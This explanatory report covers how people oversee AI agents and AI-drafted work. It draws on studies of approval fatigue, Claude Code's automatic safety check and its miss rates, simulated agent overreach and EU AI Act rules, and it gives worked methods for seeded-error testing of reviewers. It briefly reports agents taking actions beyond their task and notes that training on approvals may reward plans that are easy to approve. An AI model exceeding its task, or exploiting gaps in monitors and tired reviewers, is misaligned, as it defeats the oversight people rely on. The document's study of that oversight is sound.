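Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

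A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. People may also reject plans more often because that is the normal way to revise them. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests deserve rejection.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that the number of prompts was part of the problem.

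People also let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had probably switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in, which is still a form of oversight.

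Other users pay less attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Software that uses past approvals to predict what a user wants may therefore be inaccurate, because the user may have given those approvals out of fatigue.

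### Can people judge a plan?

Users who reject many plans may not be rejecting the right ones. A January 2026 study by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested this with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in material under review.

Participants twice rated the plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Between the two ratings, they answered the questions about assumptions, what-if questions about a key step, both or neither. Three of the five plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so comparing the two would not expose an error.

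People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and drafts, and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons), but neither differed significantly from people who got no questions. The experiment therefore gives a reason to prefer questions about assumptions to what-if questions, but only weak evidence that either is better than asking no questions.

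A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and participants' traits, ranked the four groups in the opposite order for accuracy, with the assumptions group last. It also reversed which tasks people found harder. One possible explanation is that one analysis coded right and wrong answers backwards. Until someone resolves this, an organisation shouldn't rely on assumption questions as its main safeguard.

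The study also doesn't quite test approval before work starts, because participants could already see the draft. In separate interviews with 12 people, five looked mainly at the draft first and only four began with the plan. After being asked the questions, people went back to steps they had skipped. One participant realised that the plan assumed access to information missing from the source document. A manager approving the packaging plan could check for the same problem by asking which records each step needs and whether the agent has them.

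### Who decides what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how users and an agent divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It classified decisions about what to do and when the work was finished as planning, and decisions about which files to change and which commands to run as execution.

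On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four rounds of instructions, and each instruction led to around 10 actions by the agent. The agent took about 8 actions per instruction when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions.

These figures fit the idea that people prefer to approve the overall approach, but a count of decisions doesn't show who influenced them. In the farming trial, analysts formally made every important choice and still followed the agent's preference 86% of the time. The count also treats all decisions as equally important, although a single execution decision, such as which customer list to email, can matter more than the whole plan.

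Users whom the model rated as experts in the task delegated more than novices, setting off about 12 actions per instruction compared with 5. Their sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often. Anthropic measured success partly from signs in the transcript, such as passing tests, and could not see whether anyone used the work. Still, long runs without intervention are not in themselves a sign of poor oversight.

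### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of current agents damages the human oversight it depends on. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is accurate, safe and authorised. Agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose track of the situation and, over time, lose the skills they need to judge it.

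The argument extends a point the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. She called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself, because if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when they train the next version, they may reward plans and summaries that are easy to approve.

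Their proposals for developers include:

- having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- asking for explicit verification, sometimes with alternatives, before consequential actions;
- defining what the agent may do without approval, so that people's attention goes to decisions that need judgement;
- grouping related actions into one review, with automatic checks for anything that doesn't need judgement.

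For organisations, they propose regular practice without AI, breaks and rotations, and reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve.

They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. Another is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They reply that these help, but reading them takes the same attention and skill that heavy AI use wears down. A third is that better-aligned systems will soon make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on future advances, and that current rules already require oversight.

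The paper makes two claims, and one is better supported than the other. The evidence that attention falls during repeated approval is good, and Anthropic's test adds to it. The claim that overseeing agents erodes lasting skill rests more on evidence from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early studies of AI use. This distinction matters in practice because a break may restore a reviewer's attention but will not bring back a lost skill.

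### The case for fewer approvals

If people approve almost everything, asking them less often may reduce safety only slightly and give them more time for the requests that matter. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for auto mode, in which an automatic check blocks risky actions and lets the rest run. In the test with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Manual approval would have added little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers stopped only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required approving all the other prompts by hand.

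Anthropic was testing its own product, and it compared the product with people clicking through prompts rather than with careful reviewers. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic said the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Simon Willison, who writes about software and AI, agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the newer check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

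Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. But fewer approvals may worsen the other problem they describe. A manager who sees ten requests a day will know less about the agent's work than one who sees two hundred, and may find it harder to judge the ten. Reading part of the log and doing some of the work by hand would help, though both take up some of the time saved.

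### Sorting actions by what can be undone

A practical way to reduce approvals is to sort actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much they could cost. Claude Code's auto mode already does something similar. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where users can review the changes, and sends most other actions to the automatic check. For the packaging contract, the sorting might look like this:

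| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read delivery records | Nothing changes | Very small | Runs |
| Edit the briefing in a folder that keeps old versions | Yes | Small | Runs and appears in the log |
| Email the supplier to confirm a delivery time | No | Small | Runs within set limits, with spot checks |
| Pause all packaging orders | Yes, but production may stop first | Large | Needs approval |
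| Send the rival the current price | No | Large | Needs approval |
| Give notice to the supplier | Only if the supplier agrees | Very large | Needs approval |

An action is safe to run without approval only if someone will notice a mistake and reverse it before the loss becomes serious. In the case of the paused orders, the manager can restart them with one message but can't recover two lost days of production. Some actions also become irreversible after a time. A deleted file, for example, can't be recovered once the last backup has expired.

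The procedure has five steps:

1. The team lists what the agent can do. For each action, it records how to undo it, who would notice a mistake and how much damage could occur before then.
2. Actions that are easy to reverse and could do little harm run without approval and go into a log. The team sets limits on amounts, recipients and numbers, because a hundred small payments can add up to a large one.
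3. For the remaining actions, the request shows the exact message, payment or change, the user's original instructions and the records behind it.
4. The approver writes down what will change and why before approving. If the answer is no, the approver also states whether the refusal covers only this action or the whole approach.
5. The team regularly checks whether the log contains anything that should have needed approval.

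Before the agent gives notice to the packaging supplier, the manager might write, "This ends the contract on its expiry date, and we can't withdraw it without the supplier's agreement. We are sending it now because the amended contract requires 90 days' notice." A manager who can't write this hasn't understood the request well enough to approve it. The agent shouldn't draft the statement, because the manager could then approve it with another click. The agent should also supply records rather than its own verdict on whether the action is safe, since raters in Shi's study caught fewer unsafe plans when they had AI help.

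Sorting alone may achieve little. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes a study in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants blocked less of this overreach when they set standing rules in advance than when they approved every action or had an automated check. They set most rules to "ask", and across the study people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. No experiment has shown that requiring a written statement would have prevented these approvals, and writing one could also become routine if people start copying the previous one.

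Sorting requests so that fewer need approval can leave the manager time to review each one more carefully. Five typical coding sessions, each with four instructions and ten actions per instruction, would produce 200 requests a day if every action needed approval. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each would take about 67 minutes. Hossain's participants spent slightly less than 20 seconds on each of the shortest requests, and approved more than half of the bad ones. At the 33 seconds people spent on the linked version, 200 requests would take about 110 minutes. If sorting reduces the number to 10, the manager can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes.

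Cutting the 200 requests to 10 requires strict sorting. Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do limited damage, reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction would leave 32 requests, which would take 160 minutes to review at five minutes each. The team would have to handle more actions through limits and automatic checks, or spend less time on some requests.

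Sorting also has to send enough of the harmful actions to a person. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that need approval under the new rules, *c* the catch rate when people review them carefully, and *k* the catch rate when people quickly approve or reject everything. Without any other checks, sorting catches more harmful actions only if

*s* × *c* > *k*

In Hossain's experiment, people caught 45% of bad requests with the shortest description and about 76% with the linked version. At those rates, sorting would have to send at least 59% of harmful actions to a person to catch as many as quick approval of every action. If quick approval catches only 14%, as in Anthropic's test, and careful review catches 60%, then sending 23% is enough. This comparison ignores that the harmful actions that run without approval should also be the easiest to reverse.

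The manager has about 17 of the original 67 minutes left. At 20 seconds each, that is enough to review 50 of the 190 actions that ran without approval. A random sample of that size has only a 26% chance of including a given mistake, so it makes sense to start with the largest payments, new recipients and changes that will soon become hard to undo.

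## Organising human review and testing whether it works

The person who sets up a review often doesn't carry it out. A head of purchasing may require a manager to approve every AI-assisted briefing, then see only the manager's name on each one, which doesn't show whether the manager had time to check the briefing, knew enough to find its errors, or could have stopped it. European law now attaches consequences to human review, so some organisations also need to show outsiders that their review is genuine.

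### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months.

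Neither article applies yet. Under an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The articles will not cover the packaging briefing because it is not a high-risk use.

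Knowing that an AI tool can be wrong is a weak safeguard against automation bias. The students in the cockpit and life-support experiments knew that their aids could fail, and many still followed wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An employer can make a well-designed warning ineffective by giving one reviewer 200 cases a day. A regulator can't observe awareness directly, but could ask how many known errors the reviewers catch.

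Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, affects more ordinary office work. An organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it. The organisation doesn't need a label if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling check, an automated review, a quick approval or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. If AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, the exemption no longer applies, so a company that has a model improve an approved public report must review it again or label it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of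 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

The guidelines treat internal documents and a consultant's advice to a client as unpublished, so the packaging briefing needs no label. A listed company's sustainability report needs a label unless suitable professionals, such as compliance staff, have reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

These rules exclude the most superficial reviews, but they define review by what the reviewer does, not by how many errors the reviewer finds. A compliance officer could examine a report carefully, check its facts, miss half the errors and still qualify the company for the exemption, so meeting the legal standard doesn't show that the review works.

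### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss can overrule a subordinate but needs information to know when to do so. A boss who lacks it accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests are close enough. If *E* is the chance that the boss becomes informed and *e* is the chance that the subordinate does, then

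share of decisions the subordinate controls = (1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose an AI system makes a recommendation in every case, and a manager examines 30% of the cases closely enough to form a view. The system's recommendations then decide the other 70%, although the manager signs every decision. If the manager's caseload grows, the share examined closely (*E*) falls and the system gains more control, even though job descriptions stay the same.

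The model can apply to an AI system even if it has no interests of its own, as a subordinate with a career to protect does. In the farming trial, coin flips set the agent's preferences, and those preferences largely determined what the analysts chose.

The person who signs the work usually remains responsible for it. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, writes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that David Woods described this in 1985 as a double bind, in which automation has practical authority but the human remains responsible.

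An organisation can find out how much authority its reviewers have by checking what happened the last few times one of them rejected a draft. If a purchasing manager objects to the delivery figures on the morning of the director's meeting and the briefing goes to the meeting anyway with a note attached, the manager's approval was a formality. If nobody has ever rejected a draft, either the drafts were all good or rejecting one is too difficult, and the organisation needs to find out which. Reviewers also need access to the original records and permission to miss a deadline.

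### Time to check

Figma, which sells design software, commissioned a recent YouGov survey of more than 1,000 Australian professionals and 200 senior decision-makers at organisations that use generative AI. According to Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers*, 27% of the professionals and 28% of the decision-makers said their organisation shares AI-generated work with customers and colleagues without checking it. Fifty-nine per cent of the decision-makers said fixing AI output had become one of the most time-consuming parts of their job. The professionals estimated that they spent a third of their working hours producing or checking AI material.

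These answers don't show how much work goes out unchecked. Someone could say yes because of one careless email or because nobody checks anything. The one-third figure covers both producing and reviewing material, so it doesn't measure review time alone. Figma benefits if people believe AI output needs human craft, so its choice of questions warrants some caution.

Gallup's own survey of US employees is less worrying. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users say they have spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most report no change in mental effort. Both surveys could be right, because checking may replace some of the effort people used to put into writing. It is also possible that many of Gallup's respondents check very little.

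People are poor judges of how long their work takes. Feigh cites a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial dates from 2025 and today's tools are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how long it took.

Feigh also explains why checking feels harder than the time it takes would suggest. A writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, but a reviewer doesn't know whether there is another error to find. Each error leads to a correction and another check, while an hour spent finding nothing can feel wasted.

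An organisation can make this easier by setting a time budget and saying what it covers. Suppose the packaging briefing makes 40 claims and each takes four minutes to trace, or two hours and 40 minutes in total. In half an hour, the manager can check seven or eight, so the head of purchasing should either agree which claims matter most or find more time. Otherwise the manager has to either miss the deadline or sign for more than 30 unchecked claims.

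### Does accountability help?

Experiments suggest that whether people take more care when their name is on a document depends on how they understand the responsibility. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer omission and commission errors in a flight simulation when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

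However, imposing accountability had no significant effect in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision, not only about the result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to shift their views towards it.

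A signature on a finished briefing meets few of these conditions. The manager signs after reading the AI system's recommendation, and may know that the director hopes to renew the contract. The head of purchasing could instead tell the manager at the start that a colleague with no stake in the contract will ask how the manager checked the figures. The colleague should keep any opinion about the supplier private until then. Nobody has tested this arrangement on AI-drafted reports, but it takes little more time than a signature if the conversation is short.

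### Where future reviewers come from

Holding reviewers accountable doesn't help if they don't understand the work. Many of today's reviewers learned to recognise mistakes by making them in their own work. Their successors may hand much of that work to AI and so have fewer chances to learn this way.

Anthropic tested this with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but had never used a Python library called Trio. The developers built two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the code when asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67% (*p* = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the unaided group's score, although Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily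 be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked the developers to find and diagnose errors in code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them, and Anthropic's researchers suspect that doing so taught them to debug.

The researchers also watched recordings of the group with AI and sorted most of its members by how they had used it.

| How they used AI | Developers | Average quiz score |
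|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who had AI fix their errors may have struggled more from the start, which would also explain why they took the longest. The table still gives reason to doubt that junior staff will learn to check work by asking a model to check it for them.

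The trial measured learning over about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap lasts or whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Some skills on the quiz also may not matter to future reviewers. If models rarely make coding errors, finding them by hand becomes less valuable, and judging whether the program does what the customer needs becomes more valuable. But people probably learn that judgement, too, by doing the work.

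In the purchasing team, a junior analyst might prepare every fourth supplier comparison without AI and then compare it with an AI version. The analyst could also practise on drafts with known errors. Both exercises take time from current work, so the team will probably drop them in a busy month unless the head of purchasing schedules them.

### Asking the author to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests whether people understand the work they submit. Every paper for its 2027 meeting must come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that the organisers don't want speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

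Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk. The video can't add a missing proof or correct an error in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

The rule is an experiment, and STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027. Its public list shows 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours in total. If only one person watched each video, each of the committee's 99 members would have to watch about seven hours. Reviewers will probably watch the ones they have doubts about.

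An author can also prepare for a recorded talk fairly easily by rehearsing a script that AI wrote. Answers to live questions are harder to fake, and asking the questions can take just five minutes. The director might ask the purchasing manager why the briefing uses last year's late deliveries instead of the two-year average, or how many more late deliveries it would take to change the recommendation. The best questions are ones the briefing doesn't answer, because the manager can't respond by repeating it.

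Asking people to explain work they have signed mainly helps identify those who don't understand it. A good explanation doesn't prove that the work is correct, or that the person explaining it made the decisions. The analysts in the farming trial could explain their choices, often using the agent's arguments.

### Why approval and edit rates prove little

Organisations often judge review by records that their software already keeps, such as how many drafts reviewers approve and how much they change. Neither figure is a good measure of the share of errors that reviewers catch.

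Suppose one draft in ten contains a serious error. Reviewer A rejects 60% of these drafts and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. The overall rejection rate is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 7.8%

Reviewer B rejects 7.8% of the drafts at random without reading them. Both reviewers approve 92.2%, so they can't be distinguished by their approval rates, even though Reviewer A stops 60% of the bad drafts and Reviewer B stops 7.8%.

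Edits are slightly better evidence of review because they show that someone changed the text. But a reviewer can rewrite every sentence in a briefing and still miss an incorrect notice period, while one who traces every claim in a good draft may change nothing. If managers reward edits, reviewers will make more of them, including some that introduce errors. Manzey's experiments showed a similar weakness in logs of which sources a reviewer opened.

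### Running a seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the organisation puts known mistakes into drafts and counts how many the reviewers find. Hossain's and Ghosh's experiments used a similar method, and a workplace can run a simpler version.

1. **Choose realistic errors.** Past corrections are a good source. For the packaging team, the list might include an outdated notice period, a delivery count that leaves out rescheduled deliveries, a missing lawsuit and a cause that the records don't support.
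2. **Tell reviewers that tests will happen, but not when.** The results should lead to changes in the process. If they lead to punishment, reviewers will warn each other about the tests.
3. **Put the errors into copies.** One person keeps the original draft and a list of the changes. Only the original can go to the director, after that person has added the reviewer's valid corrections.
4. **Include sound drafts and surprising but true statements.** Without them, a reviewer could score well by objecting to everything.
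5. **Count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies it.** Sending a draft back because the introduction is too long doesn't count.
6. **Show reviewers the answers soon afterwards**, including any correct statements they rejected.

Suppose the reviewers find 18 of 30 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. Another 30 errors might have given a different result, so the organisation needs a margin of error. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives the 95% interval as

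(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The true catch rate could therefore be below half or as high as three quarters. With 72 caught out of 120, the interval narrows to about 51% to 68%.

The test can distinguish a review that catches most errors from one that catches few, but it is not precise enough to measure small improvements. If the team introduces a checklist and then catches 23 of 30 errors, the increase from 60% to 77% could still be due to chance (*p* of about 0.16). The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. Thirty errors in three drafts reviewed by one tired person provide less information than thirty spread over many drafts and reviewers.

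The results for each kind of error are often more useful than the total. The 18 catches might break down like this:

| Kind of error | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 10 | 9 |
| Outdated or misread source | 10 | 6 |
| Missing fact | 10 | 3 |

Ten errors of each kind are too few for precise rates, but a gap between nine and three is unlikely to be chance (*p* of about 0.02). This team's reviewers probably need to search the supplier's file for what the draft leaves out, but they don't need to spend longer checking figures.

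The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of seeded errors. The same reviewers would catch about 81% if 24 of the 30 errors were wrong figures and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds. A supplier of review services could therefore report a high catch rate by seeding mostly easy errors, so anyone judging the test should ask to see the errors as well as the score.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

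A seeded-error test can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 by having people look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

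Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people were about as good at telling images with targets from those without, but were less willing to report one. They therefore missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. This shift makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it is dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

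Reading a briefing is different from searching an image, so the exact rates won't carry over, but the same pressure probably exists. A reviewer whose last 50 drafts were fine has good reason to expect the same of the next one, and will need stronger evidence before objecting. As AI systems improve, their remaining errors may therefore become harder for people to catch, even if the errors are no more subtle.

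Airports have used seeded errors against this problem for years. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into X-ray images of real bags during normal shifts, then notifies the screener that the threat was a test. This measures how well screeners perform and gives them something to find on days when every real bag is harmless.

An office that copies this has to decide how often to insert errors. If a team reviews 40 drafts a week, one inserted error in every 20 drafts gives two a week, so collecting 30 takes 15 weeks. One in every five gives 30 in less than four weeks, but reviewers will see errors much more often than usual and probably catch a larger share of them. The slower test gives a more realistic catch rate, though even that may be too high if real errors are rarer still.

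The faster version may be better for training. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. A team could spend 20 minutes on error-filled drafts before a long review session and use drafts with sparse errors for measurement.

### Adding a second reviewer

If one reviewer catches 60% of errors, an organisation might ask a second to check the same work. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, before the user acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control.

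How much the second reviewer adds depends on whether both people miss the same errors. If each misses 40% and their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both still miss 40%, and the second review has achieved nothing. Between these extremes,

share missed by both = *m*² + φ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 40% and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%.

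Two reviewers will probably miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. In another flight simulation study, which Skitka, Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Each person may also check less carefully because the other is checking.

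The team can measure the overlap by having both reviewers check the same seeded drafts separately. If each misses 12 of 30 errors and 8 of those are the same, together they miss 27%, whereas they would be expected to miss 16% if their misses were independent. Giving them different jobs should reduce the overlap. For the packaging briefing, one could trace the draft's claims to their sources while the other starts from the supplier's file and lists what the briefing should mention. Neither should see the other's notes until both have finished.

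A second reviewer also adds mistaken objections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct statements and either can insist on a change, up to 20% of correct statements could end up wrong. Requiring evidence for each change limits these errors, but someone has to settle disagreements.

Two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain, without any seeding. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a long report and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first had found, which suggests a catch rate of about 50%, so the report contains about 20 errors. The two reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. If both tend to notice the same obvious errors, the true number is higher, and the estimate can't include errors that neither could have recognised.
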